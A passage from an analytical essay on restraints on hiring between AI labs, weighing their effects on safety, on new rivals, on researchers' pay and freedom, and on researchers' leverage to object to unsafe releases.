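and the restraint fails once p is greater than 1 ÷ k. If k is 4, blocking 100 researchers prevents 100 units of harm. If 20 of them go to the careless developer, they do 80 units, and the restraint still comes out ahead by 20. If 30 go, they do 120, and the public would have been safer without it. The break-even point is 25.

Some of the others, instead of staying where they are, will join a lab outside the restraint that is about as careful as the one they wanted, so blocking them achieves nothing. If they make up a share q, the break-even point falls to (1 − q) ÷ k.

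| Harm of a move to a careless developer (k) | Break-even share if everyone else stays put | Break-even share if 40% join an equally careful lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 25% | 15% |
| 10 | 10% | 6% |
| 20 | 5% | 3% |

The 4 is only an illustration, but it can be derived from two factors. Evidence from chip engineers suggests that a recruit teaches more to a company whose methods are less advanced or less settled. Suppose she speeds up a trailing open-weight developer twice as much as she would have sped up a leading lab. Suppose also that each month of progress at the developer is twice as dangerous as a month at the lab, because outsiders can strip the safeguards from the weights. Multiplying the two factors gives 4.

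The number k could also be below 1. A developer six months behind the frontier mostly builds things that others have already built, and if it is also short of chips, one good recruit may not change much. If she adds half as much progress there, and that progress is no more dangerous, then k is 0.5 and the restraint still reduces the overall danger, even if every blocked researcher goes. The worst destination is probably a careless developer that has plenty of computing power and is close enough to the frontier for a few recruits to put it in the lead.

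Mistral is a hard case to judge. It received the lowest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, it releases open weights, and no pact among American labs would bind it. DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% to 18.6% in about three years, and Nolan names Mistral and Anthropic as the main gainers. If a pact stopped Anthropic from hiring DeepMind's European staff, Mistral would be an obvious alternative. But Mistral has far less computing power than the leading American labs, so k might be 2 or less. In that case, the pact could still improve safety on balance even if nearly half of the blocked researchers went to Mistral.

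No study has measured p for AI researchers. When no pact was in force, about 40% of DeepMind's leavers already went somewhere other than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, and some of them surely went to careful employers. A pact leaves researchers many more outside employers to choose from than a paid restriction that covers all competitors. Such a restriction pushes people towards moving abroad or waiting, and a researcher on full pay for six months may well wait.

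### Researchers who want to leave a careless lab

Some moves reduce harm because they take a capable person out of a careless lab, but the calculation so far has assumed that every blocked move would have done some harm. xAI says eight people left it for OpenAI in 2025. The Future of Life Institute later gave xAI an F and OpenAI a C. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so a rule that kept those eight people there would have left them building strong models with few people to check the work.

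These cases quickly reduce the number of researchers who can go to careless developers before the restraint does more harm than good. Suppose 20 of 100 blocked researchers were trying to leave a careless lab for a careful one, and keeping each of them there does 2 units of harm. The other 80 blocks prevent 80 units of harm, so the net benefit falls from 100 units to 40. With k at 4, the number who can go to careless developers falls from 25 to 10. If the would-be leavers make up more than a third of the blocked researchers, the restraint does more harm than good even if nobody goes to a careless developer.

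Recent moves from DeepMind roughly balance out. Of those who left, 39% went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which score higher than DeepMind in the index, and 21% went to Meta, which scores lower. Weighted by the number who went to each, the three labs average 2.10, against DeepMind's 2.01. The experts' grades are too rough for that difference to mean anything. A pact that stopped all these moves would therefore not have kept researchers away from less careful labs on average, and any safety benefit would have to come from slower spread of know-how or a calmer race.

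A restraint could exempt moves to a more careful lab, but someone would have to decide which labs qualify. OpenAI and DeepMind are only 0.27 points apart on the institute's scale, and another rater could easily reverse their order. An exemption based on today's index would also let Anthropic recruit from every rival while barring those rivals from recruiting its staff. A cruder rule would be easier to defend. It would let people leave any developer that has published no safety policy or refuses outside testing, whichever lab they want to join. That would free staff at the worst-rated companies without requiring an official to rank the best ones.

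## Checking whether restraints shut out new rivals

A new AI lab needs people who have trained large models, and most of them work for incumbents, the labs that already lead the market when a restraint begins. If those people must stay with their employer or wait before moving to a new lab, starting one becomes slower and more expensive. Incumbents also miss out on potential recruits, but they keep their existing staff, chips and customers.

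Suppose two companies each hire 40 researchers who must wait six months before starting work. One already has 2,000 technical staff, so 98% of its enlarged workforce can work from the first day. The other is a start-up with no other staff, so it can do nothing for those six months. The delay would hurt the start-up more than the cost of paying its recruits while they waited. At $1 million a year each, that would come to $20 million, a small sum for a well-funded AI start-up.

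Kang and Fleming (2020), in *Non-competes, business dynamism, and concentration*, describe other advantages of size. A large company can pay a recruit's old employer to waive a non-compete clause, and it can afford lawyers if that fails. It can also place the recruit in a division that does not compete with the old employer until the clause expires. Google could put a language-model researcher to work on advertising for a year, but a company that only trains language models has no unrelated division to put her in. Start-ups also fail more often, and a researcher whose non-compete might then keep her from taking a similar job has reason to choose a safer employer.

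But a start-up may want non-competes of its own, because it often has little besides its ideas and its people. A non-compete can stop a richer company from taking both.

### What happened in Florida after 1996

Florida strengthened its non-compete law in July 1996. The state's courts could no longer refuse to enforce a clause because it caused the employee hardship or conflicted with public policy. Kang and Fleming used census data from 1993 to 1999, leaving out 1996, to compare Florida's metropolitan areas with those of other states. They counted new business sites, such as offices and shops, by the size of the company that owned them.

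Relative to the other states, companies with fewer than 50 employees opened 5.6% fewer sites in Florida after the change, while companies with more than 1,000 opened 8.5% more. Employment rose by about 15% at the large companies and barely changed at the small ones. The large companies' share of all jobs, which had been 40.6%, rose by 2.1 percentage points.

The evidence that large companies' openings rose is stronger than the evidence that small companies' openings fell. Both results hold when Kang and Fleming compare Florida only with areas that had similar industries. When they use only seven areas near the state line, large companies' openings rise by roughly a quarter, but small companies' openings fall by only 0.2%.

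Some large companies may have opened in Florida instead of Georgia, a choice AI companies would not have if a restraint covered their whole industry. The data also do not separate industries, so a hotel chain counts the same as a software company. Kang and Fleming themselves present Florida as a single case.

### Companies founded by people who leave

A spin-out is a company that people start after leaving an established one. Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara (2014), in *Enforcing Covenants Not to Compete*, studied spin-outs among about 5.5 million new companies in 30 American states between 1990 and 2008. States that enforce non-competes strictly may differ from lenient ones in many other ways, so they used law firms as a comparison group, because no state enforces non-competes against lawyers.

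For each state, they measured the gap between spin-outs in the founders' old industry and other new companies. They subtracted the same gap among law firms, then looked at how the result varied with the strictness of state law. Each extra point on their strictness index was associated with a 0.13 percentage-point lower entry rate for such spin-outs. Those that did appear started with 1.1% more employees and were slightly more likely to survive their first year. Their founders had also earned more in their old jobs.

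*Screening Spinouts* (2018), the published version, found that stricter enforcement did not reduce the number of other new companies. But those companies were smaller and more likely to fail early, as one would expect if they had trouble hiring. A restraint in AI would therefore probably do little to stop a famous researcher with investors, though it would do more to stop a less well-known team and would make hiring harder for both.

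*Born Different* (Baslandze and Vardishvili, 2025) examined 63,561 American companies that first applied for a patent between 1981 and 1999. It counted a company as a spin-out if an inventor on its first year's patents, whether a founder or an early recruit, had previously patented at another company. Spin-outs made up 28% of the new companies but produced 52.8% of the group's patents, and those from technological leaders did best. After 15 years, about 36% of spin-outs were still active, compared with 20% of the others. Each extra point of strictness in state law was associated with roughly 3% to 4% fewer spin-outs.

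Incumbents also have a reason to fear spin-outs. Baslandze and Vardishvili compared companies that lost an inventor to a spin-out with companies that lost one to another established firm. The patenting rate of those that lost an inventor to a spin-out fell by about 8% more in the following year and didn't recover until the fifth year. A restraint that keeps people from starting companies therefore protects incumbents from this setback as well as holding back new rivals.

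Michigan provides evidence against this. The economist Gerald Carlino studied the same accidental change of law that slowed inventors' moves there and found little or no effect on the number of start-ups, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Does Judicial Enforcement of Noncompete Agreements Negatively Impact Startup Activity*. High-technology start-ups even became more common relative to states that did not enforce noncompete clauses. Reinmuth and Rockall also found little change in the number of new businesses, although Jeffers found fewer.

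Part of the disagreement may come from mixing different kinds of workers and companies. The Economic Innovation Group's *The Effects of Noncompete Agreement Reforms* (2023) reports that limiting non-competes for highly paid workers with sought-after skills led to new businesses, while reforms that covered only low earners did not. AI researchers belong to the first group. On balance, a restraint would probably reduce the number of new labs, but nobody can say by how much.

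### Who hired AI workers between 2010 and 2022

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (October 2026) examines whether a few companies were taking over the hiring of AI workers even without a new restraint. Li, Zheng and colleagues searched about 535 million employment records for AI jobs and traced moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia.

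The tenth of companies that hired the most AI workers took 55.8% of all AI workers who moved in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The same share for other workers stayed near 83%, so AI hiring was becoming more like other hiring, which was already concentrated. Past hiring also helped companies attract workers slightly more in AI. In the United States, a company that had hired twice as many AI workers as another later attracted about 2.06 times as many, compared with 1.95 times for other workers.

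The group of leading companies nevertheless kept changing. Li and colleagues define a market's core as the top tenth of companies on a measure that gives more weight to hires from well-connected employers. In the United States, 72.6% of core companies in AI hiring stayed in the core from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in other hiring. Each year 3.6% of the companies outside the AI core moved into it, about three times the rate in other hiring.

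A company could therefore take a leader's place while workers were fairly free to move. Li and colleagues did not test the effects of restraints, but a restraint would block one of the ways outsiders rise. Incumbents would have a financial reason to welcome that, since a more central position in the network was associated with a higher company value the following year.

The data stop in 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they don't include Meta's 2025 offers, the rapid growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, or any start-up founded since. They also cover all kinds of AI work, and the ten most central American companies in 2022 included Walmart and General Motors. In Zeki Data's more recent figures, DeepMind's share of hires falls, which suggests that frontier labs' positions still change quickly.

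### The start-ups that a restraint would have caught

Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop, founded in August 2026, aims to build AI that can solve problems in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean (2026) reports in *Our Seed Round* that it had raised $1.2 billion and employed 43 people by December. Thousands of people applied within 24 hours of the launch, and the founders held more than 400 interviews.

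A hiring pact among the leading labs would not have stopped any of this, because a start-up outside the pact could hire from every member, as Facebook once hired from Google. If California allowed non-competes, a one-year non-compete at Google would have prevented Dean and his co-founders from starting until August 2027, and anyone they wanted from another frontier lab might have had to wait as well.

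Recursive Superintelligence, which wants to build AI that improves itself, would have faced a bigger obstacle, because its founders came from Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Salesforce, and any of the four could have delayed it. According to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026), it had fewer than 30 employees and no released product when it raised that money in May 2026, which shows that people with such backgrounds can find money more easily than colleagues.

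A non-compete does not always keep a senior person from starting a company. Nolan reports that David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is now worth $5.1 billion. It is in London, where courts enforce reasonable non-competes. Google may not have had one with him, or may have chosen not to use it.

An employer may also prefer to invest in the new company rather than sue it. Google's parent, Alphabet, invested in Discovery Loop, and its venture arm, GV, backed Recursive Superintelligence. If employers could enforce non-competes against founders, they could release those who offered them shares and block those who threatened them most. New companies would still appear, but fewer would be independent of the incumbents.

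### When free bidding helps the rich labs

Free movement also lets incumbents hire away a start-up's staff. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion for her company, Thinking Machines Lab, in July 2025 at a $12 billion valuation. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta later that year. In one week of January 2026, OpenAI hired back two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, and a founding researcher, Sam Schoenholz.

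Kahn and Goldman (2026) explain in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* why even a rich start-up struggles to keep staff. It cannot offer many of them as much cash as Meta or OpenAI can. Its shares may one day be worth billions, but they are riskier than Google's or Meta's, which staff can sometimes sell within months. Incumbents also get priority when they buy chips. An unnamed former OpenAI researcher suggested that OpenAI had seen a chance to disrupt Murati's fundraising, but this is one person's guess.

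Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had the same problem as Thinking Machines. It had raised $1 billion but lost another co-founder, Daniel Gross, to Meta.

Still, the losses did not destroy Thinking Machines. In July 2026 it released Inkling, an open-weight model that it admits is not the best available (Constantin, 2026, *Thinking Machines Inkling*). By November a third of its team had left, some of them for Meta, according to Стаценко in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, a Russian business report. Yet the company was preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion, more than three times its 2025 valuation. It had been discussing a valuation of $50 billion before the January departures, so they may have lowered its valuation.

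A hiring pact among incumbents could make such raids on start-ups more common. If OpenAI and Meta could not recruit from each other, start-ups would be the obvious place to look for people with the same experience.

### A ban on all moves, or a limit on the biggest buyers

Restraints differ in which side of this contest they help.

| Restraint | Can leavers start a lab? | Can a new lab hire from incumbents? | Can incumbents hire from a new lab? |
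|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring pact among the leading labs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-competes or garden leave at every company | After a wait | After a wait | After a wait |
| Ban on all moves between AI developers | Yes, unless the ban covers founders | No | No |
| Limit on hiring by the largest labs | Yes | Yes | Up to the limit |
| Limit on buying whole teams | Yes | Yes | A few people at a time |

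A ban on all moves would protect a start-up that already had its staff, but would stop later ones from hiring anyone with experience. The number of serious labs would stay roughly what it was when the ban began.

A limit on the largest labs avoids that, but may also discourage people from joining start-ups. Researchers take the risk partly because they can go back to a big company if things go badly. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in July 2026 after months of illness (Ramesh, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*). A strict limit could have blocked her move. Investors also like knowing that a rich company may eventually pay for the team, as Google did for Noam Shazeer's.

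A limit on hiring teams would interfere with far fewer people. For instance, a large lab that wanted to hire three or more of a start-up's founding researchers within a year might have to notify a regulator and wait for approval. This rule would have covered OpenAI's hires from Thinking Machines in January, but not Meta's hiring of Tulloch or Gross. A lab could also avoid the rule by spreading its offers over a longer period, so the rule would slow team hiring more than prevent it.

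In one such case, in March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, including two of its founders, and paid for a license to its technology. That September, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the arrangement counted as a merger even though Microsoft had not bought the company, but cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter.

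The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but Inflection's sales were too small for an automatic review. Seven member states had asked the Commission to take the case, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's top court ruled that the Commission could not accept such referrals. In the United States, the press reported federal inquiries into the Inflection deal in 2024 and into Google's deal with Character.AI in 2025.

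At least in Britain, regulators can therefore sometimes use existing merger law to examine the purchase of a team. But the test is whether customers would lose a useful competitor. A start-up with a brilliant team and no product probably wouldn't count as one, even though its know-how might matter a great deal to the AI race.

### Whether fewer labs would be safer

Keeping newcomers out might make AI safer. In some models of the race, labs take fewer risks when there are fewer of them. Some of the newcomers are also doing work that worries safety researchers. Discovery Loop has run more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents try to improve its models and infrastructure, and Recursive Superintelligence aims to make AI improve itself. Neither company appears in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Fewer labs would also be easier to inspect, since a body like Britain's AI Security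 Institute could test five developers far more thoroughly than fifteen.

But keeping these founders at Google or Meta would not stop them from working on the same problems, and they would have more chips there. Baslandze and Vardishvili's results suggest that the incumbent would also avoid a temporary slowdown. Fewer companies would compete to develop AI, but those that remained might develop it faster.

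A restraint also protects incumbents regardless of how careful they are. These include Meta and xAI, which score poorly in the Future of Life Institute's index. Anthropic, which scores best, was founded by people who left OpenAI, so a restraint strong enough to stop new labs in 2020 would have prevented its founding.

Shutting out rivals would also concentrate power in fewer labs, which would be harder to check. In June 2026 Murati argued that AI has too few structural checks, as Dina (2026) reports in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*. She has an interest in saying so because she runs a challenger, but the concern is reasonable. If a government relied on two labs for its own systems, it would hesitate to order either to withdraw a dangerous model. If both labs told a regulator that a safety test was impractical, there would be no third lab to prove them wrong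 by running it.

New labs do not remove this problem if they depend on the same few suppliers and investors. Nvidia was in talks to provide about half of a $5 billion to $6 billion funding round for Thinking Machines (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*), and it also backed Recursive Superintelligence. Even so, a company with its own managers and models can decide differently about safety, while a team inside Google would need its employer's consent to do so.

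A government that wants fewer labs could limit their number more directly by requiring a license to train the most powerful models and granting one only to developers that accept outside testing. This could exclude a careless incumbent as easily as a careless newcomer.

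## Counting what researchers lose in pay and freedom

A restraint can cost researchers money even if they never try to leave. Companies raise pay partly because they fear losing people, so an engineer at Google may get a raise because Apple has been calling her colleagues. If the calls stop, pay grows more slowly for everyone. For one researcher,

cost = lower pay while she stays + pay she misses while waiting to start a new job + what it is worth to her to work where she prefers

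Economists have estimated how restraining competition for workers affects pay in other parts of the technology industry, and the cost of waiting is easy to calculate. The freedom to choose an employer has no market price, but it can be worth a lot, since many of the staff at Britain's AI Security Institute gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there.

### How the Silicon Valley pact lowered salaries

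Matthew Gibson, an economist at Williams College, estimated what the pact cost employees in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2024). Using salaries that employees had reported to Glassdoor, he compared pay at eight companies with pay at other technology firms. Seven of the eight were in the pact, and the other, eBay, had a similar agreement. A federal investigation ended the agreements at a time the companies did not choose, so he could see how pay changed once competition resumed.

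Gibson found that the agreements had lowered salaries by 5.6%. Gibson's earlier summary, *Policy Brief* (2021), which gives more detail, put the figure at 5%. The data run from 2007 to 2018, and the most common comparison firms are Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco. Salaries at the eight companies had caught up by 2012. Stock bonuses were about 40% lower during the agreements, though the data on bonuses are much less complete. The affected workers earned an average salary of about $93,000 in 2009 dollars, and nearly a third had an advanced degree.

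The data begin two years after the first agreements, so the estimate depends on how pay changed when the agreements ended. Some of the catch-up in pay may reflect competition from Facebook, which prompted Google's 10% raise in 2010, rather than the end of the agreements. But the employees' expert in the lawsuit mostly found losses of 1.6% to 10% of total pay, which is consistent with Gibson's figure.

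The companies paid back only a small part of what employees lost. The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* reports that employees lost at least $3.1 billion, or about $28,000 each over five years, while the companies paid $435 million. Judge Lucy Koh's final order, *In re* (Koh, 2015), compares the same payment with the employees' estimate of $3.07 billion. The two loss estimates are nearly equal, but Gibson's covers 109,048 people and the settlement covered 64,466. By the employees' estimate, those 64,466 people lost an average of about $47,500 each and got back about $5,900.

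Employees in the wage-poaching case might have received more than $100,000 each if they had won at trial, because antitrust law triples damages, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the wage-poaching settlement change how tech companies recruit?* A company that returns 14 cents of every dollar it saved has little financial reason to regret a no-poach agreement. Executives now face a greater personal risk. The law firm WSGR reports that a Nevada jury in 2025 convicted a former executive of conspiring to hold down the pay of home health workers, and that he was sentenced to 40 months. This was the Justice Department's first guilty verdict in a criminal case about competition for workers.

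### What happened when Hawaii banned non-competes

In July 2015 Hawaii banned non-competes in new contracts, but only at technology businesses. In *Locked In?*, Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues (2022) compared the state's technology workers both with technology workers elsewhere and with other workers in Hawaii, so that they would not mistake a boom in technology or in Hawaii for an effect of the ban.

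After the ban, new hires' monthly earnings rose by 4.2%, and technology workers left their jobs about 11% more often. Average pay for all technology workers rose by only 0.7%, which makes sense because many still had their old contracts. The gain for new hires was about 5.5% in the first year but less than 2% in the following nine months. With less than two years of data from one state, it is hard to tell which figure is closer to the lasting effect.

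The same study followed workers in 30 states between 1991 and 2008. Eight years after starting a job in a state with average enforcement, technology workers had held about 8% fewer jobs and earned 4.6% less in total than similar workers in a state that did not enforce non-competes. They did not earn more in any of those years, so employers do not seem to have paid them for accepting the restriction.

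The evidence is less consistent for top earners. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that their results held for the top 2% of earners. But they also cite studies in which doctors and chief executives earned more in states that enforced non-competes more strictly, and one in which chief executives earned less. Someone with a lawyer and several offers may be able to demand extra pay for signing, which a new graduate usually can't do.

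### Applying these percentages to AI labs

OpenAI offers robotics engineers base salaries of up to $500,000, according to *Salariu de 500.000 dolari pe an pentru un inginer* (Tătaru, 2026), a Romanian business report. A 5.6% cut to that top salary would cost an engineer $28,000 a year, about as much as the average employee in Gibson's study lost over five years.

But base salary is often the smaller part of what a lab pays. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the company's average cost per employee at $106,920 a month, or about $1.28 million a year. Stock made up $1.1 billion of that quarter's $1.7 billion, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's stock market filing. The average includes benefits and payroll taxes, and a few very large awards probably raise it, so a typical engineer may get much less.

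| Person | Yearly pay | Loss at 4.6% (non-competes) | Loss at 5.6% (hiring pact) | Loss if a pact cuts cash by 5.6% and stock by 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI robotics engineer, top base salary only | $500,000 | $23,000 | $28,000 | $28,000 |
| Average Anthropic employee | $1.28 million | $59,000 | $72,000 | $357,000 |
| Researcher with a four-year, $300 million offer from Meta, all in stock | $75 million | $3.5 million | $4.2 million | $30 million |

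A hiring pact would cost the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top companies a total of between $360 million and $1.8 billion a year, assuming they earn Anthropic's average pay. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about stock.

Even the highest figure in the table may be too low for the most sought-after researchers. Meta offered one researcher $75 million a year because it was bidding against rivals. If a pact had ruled out those bids and she had received the average Anthropic package instead, she would have lost 98% of the offer. We can't estimate how likely such a loss is from the Silicon Valley studies, because they cover salaries that employers set in fairly regular bands, with no one earning 50 times the average.

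Reported offers are also a poor guide to what anyone receives. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), says that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch a package that could have reached $1.5 billion with the highest bonuses and exceptional stock performance. He turned it down, joined months later on undisclosed terms and announced in September 2026 that he was leaving. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* calculates that Anthropic's employee stock awards were worth an average of $43.9 million per worker at the listing price. That average doesn't subtract what employees must pay to exercise their options, and it is a poor measure of what a typical employee holds.

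An AI pact might also lower ordinary salaries by more than 5.6%. The Silicon Valley companies had about two agreements each, and Gibson's earlier estimate works out to roughly 2.5% per agreement. In a pact among five labs, each lab would have four partners, so salaries would fall by about 10% if the effects added up. They could fall further because few other employers can make full use of someone who trains very large models. But investors are eager to fund the best-known researchers, who would soon leave to found their own start-ups if a lab underpaid them.

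### Whether the limits are fair

Researchers lose freedom as well as pay. The economist Alan Krueger, whom Balasubramanian and colleagues quote, objected that such practices also keep people "from working where they would prefer to work". This matters more for specialists, because fewer employers can use their skills. Hawaii's lawmakers made that argument for their ban in *HI HB1090* (Hawaii Legislature, 2015), writing that a non-compete "imposes a special hardship" on technology workers who have trained for specific jobs.

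The objection is strongest when a researcher thinks her lab's work is dangerous. She can always resign, but if a restraint bars her from every lab she considers more careful, she must either continue work she believes could kill people or give up her career, at least for a time. Many countries excuse conscientious objectors from fighting even in wartime, when they restrict other freedoms severely, so it would be odd to give less weight to a civilian engineer's conscience.

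Supporters of restraint can answer that people in other dangerous or sensitive jobs accept limits. Retired American military officers need permission to work for a foreign government. Senior federal officials may not lobby their old departments for at least a year after leaving, and people who have handled state secrets must keep them for life. If AI researchers have know-how that could help someone cause a catastrophe, their freedom to take it anywhere should also have limits.

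That is a reasonable argument for some limits, but most of these rules let people continue in their profession. A nuclear weapons designer, for example, can move from the Los Alamos laboratory to Livermore. Public authorities also set these rules, whereas hiring pacts are made by employers who save money from them. The comparison therefore supports duties of secrecy, or limits on working for particular foreign governments, more than it supports stopping a researcher from joining another American lab.

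Supporters can also point out that AI researchers are rich. Gibson defended his concern for Silicon Valley engineers by noting that the government's 2018 income limit for low-income housing assistance around San Francisco was $117,400. That defense doesn't work for someone who earns $1.28 million and loses $72,000. Governments take far more than that from high earners in tax, but tax revenue goes to the public, while the money a lab saves through a pact goes to its shareholders or into building AI faster. High pay also doesn't help someone who objects to the work itself.

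How much it is fair to restrict researchers' freedom depends on what the public gets in return. A few hundred million dollars a year would be a small price for a clear reduction in the risk of catastrophe. But the evidence that restraint would reduce the risk is weak, and in some models of the AI race it increases the risk. People who accept limits on dangerous work usually expect some evidence that the limits make it safer.

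### Who else would be caught

Restraints often bind workers who have no dangerous knowledge. Conversable Economist reports that non-competes have spread well beyond highly paid managers and professionals, although the economic case for them is strongest in jobs that depend on specialized knowledge. *People in Hawaii need job mobility especially in tech*, a 2015 Civil Beat opinion article, describes a woman who sold trinkets and tour packages to Japanese visitors. Her former employer barred her from that work for three years, and she drove a bus to support her family.

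A restraint on everyone at a frontier lab would be similarly broad. Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees, while David Luan would trust fewer than 150 people with a frontier lab's computing budget. The restraint would also cover recruiters, accountants and junior engineers. Junior staff have particular reason to worry because they have less bargaining power, have had less time to build up savings or stock, and can raise their pay mainly by means such as changing jobs. Keeping them from changing jobs would do little for safety, since they have watched few large training runs.

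Under a non-compete, researchers on work visas could also lose the right to stay in the United States. Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAi are filing for more H 1B* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI filed for more H-1B visas in 2026, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft cut their filings. The H-1B, the main American work visa for skilled professionals, depends on an employer's sponsorship. A holder whose job ends generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. If a six-month non-compete kept her from the only employers willing to sponsor her, she might have to leave and take her know-how with her. Garden leave would avoid this only if immigration officials treated her as still employed.

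### Designs that cost researchers less

Paid leave can remove much of the financial loss, but how much depends on whether the pay includes stock. Suppose an average Anthropic employee has to wait six months to start a job with the same pay. An unpaid restriction would cost her about $640,000. If Anthropic paid everything except stock, she would still lose about $415,000. She would lose no pay only if her stock awards also continued on schedule. Even then, she would spend half a year away from a field that changes quickly, which is a good reason to keep the term short.

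Consent would also make a restraint fairer, provided the researcher had a real choice. Signing a standard contract is weak evidence of a real choice, since technology workers in states that enforced non-competes did not seem to earn more for accepting them. A lab could instead let each recruit choose between a contract with six months' leave and a yearly payment for accepting it, and a contract with neither. The payment needed to persuade people would measure what they lose better than any percentage from Silicon Valley. If the best-informed researchers refused even a large payment, that would show how highly they value being able to leave.

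Researchers don't get this choice under a hiring pact, because the labs make the agreement with each other. The Silicon Valley companies also kept theirs secret. Glassdoor users rated their pay and career opportunities lower while the pact lasted, but their ratings of senior management hardly changed, so Gibson infers that most probably did not know about it. Publishing a pact would at least let recruits consider it before joining a lab.

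An exemption for safety or public work would help researchers who object to what their lab is doing, but they could have to take a large pay cut to use it. The British AI Security Institute's maximum pay of about $195,000 is 85% less than Anthropic's average cost per employee. American government jobs are also mostly closed to foreign citizens, who may need the exemption most because their visas limit their other choices. The exemption should therefore also cover universities and safety nonprofits that can sponsor visas, and safety teams at other labs, where researchers would lose less pay.

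## Weighing the loss of researchers' threat to quit

Restraints also affect researchers who never move, because a lab has less reason to listen to people who can't easily leave. The economist Albert Hirschman set out the underlying idea in a 1970 book on how people respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers can tell from a departure that something is wrong, but they learn what it is from complaints, which carry more weight when the person complaining could go elsewhere.

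Hirschman also saw that easy exit can weaken voice. When a public school declines, the parents who care most about quality move their children first, and the school loses its best-informed critics. strategy+business' *Exit strategies* describes how he applied this idea to companies. Managers often prefer critics to leave, so rival companies may exchange critics without improving. Less competition can then help by making people stay and argue. On this view, a hiring restraint might make labs safer by keeping worried researchers inside.

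But a manager can sideline or dismiss an employee who complains, which a school can't easily do to a parent. An employee with nowhere else to go may therefore keep quiet.

### What gives the threat its force

A researcher's threat to quit is most serious for a lab when she is hard to replace, rivals would hire her at once, her colleagues would probably follow her, and she can leave without losing her shares. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites the researcher Haydn Belfield, who credits AI workers' successes as activists to their shared culture and to the bargaining power they have because their skills are scarce and in high demand.

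Restraints reduce researchers' bargaining power. Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2023), in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, found that stricter enforcement of non-competes lowers pay by leaving workers fewer outside options and keeping them from taking advantage of tight labor markets. They didn't measure workers' influence over an employer's conduct, but a researcher needs an outside offer to back demands about conduct as well as pay.

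A researcher who earns $2 million a year and has an equal offer from another lab loses no pay if she quits because her lab is about to release a model she thinks is unsafe. If a non-compete keeps her out of work for a year without pay, quitting costs her $2 million.

Now suppose that 40 such researchers want the lab to delay the release, and that the delay would cost it $100 million. Each departure costs the lab $3 million in lost work, plus $2 million because a rival gains the researcher. Making researchers wait a year before joining a rival halves the rival's gain. The lab delays the release only if departures would otherwise cost it more than $100 million.

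| Terms of leaving | Cost to each researcher | How many of the 40 would leave | Lab's loss per departure | Lab's total loss | Does it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | Nothing | 30 | $5 million | $150 million | Yes |
| Leavers forfeit shares they have already earned | $5 million | 3 | $5 million | $15 million | No |
| One-year bar without pay | $2 million | 10 | $4 million | $40 million | No |
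| One year of garden leave on full pay | A year away from the field | 20 | $6 million | $120 million | Yes |
| Hiring pact that leaves only jobs at $500,000 | $1.5 million a year | 5 | $3 million | $15 million | No |

The numbers of leavers are guesses meant to show how much the terms matter. Fully paid garden leave preserves much of the threat because the lab loses each leaver's work and still has to pay her $2 million. If the lab paid salary but withheld stock, the result would be much closer to that of an unpaid bar.

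Even without restraints on competition for talent, leaving usually costs researchers money. Stock made up most of Anthropic's spending on staff in one recent quarter, and employees who leave normally forfeit their unvested stock unless the new employer replaces it. Researchers therefore already have less leverage than the competition for them suggests.

### Google's military contracts in 2018 and 2026

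In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage with AI under a program called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter demanding that Google cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for warfare, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Dropping the contract cost Google little, since it was reportedly worth about $9 million at first and the company had more than $100 billion in yearly revenue. Press coverage and criticism from academics added to the pressure.

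A similar dispute began in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which said they hoped their leaders would refuse too. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signers on February 27. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. By March 10, Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900. Separately, more than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote to Jeff Dean, then its chief scientist, asking for the same limits, according to The Decoder.

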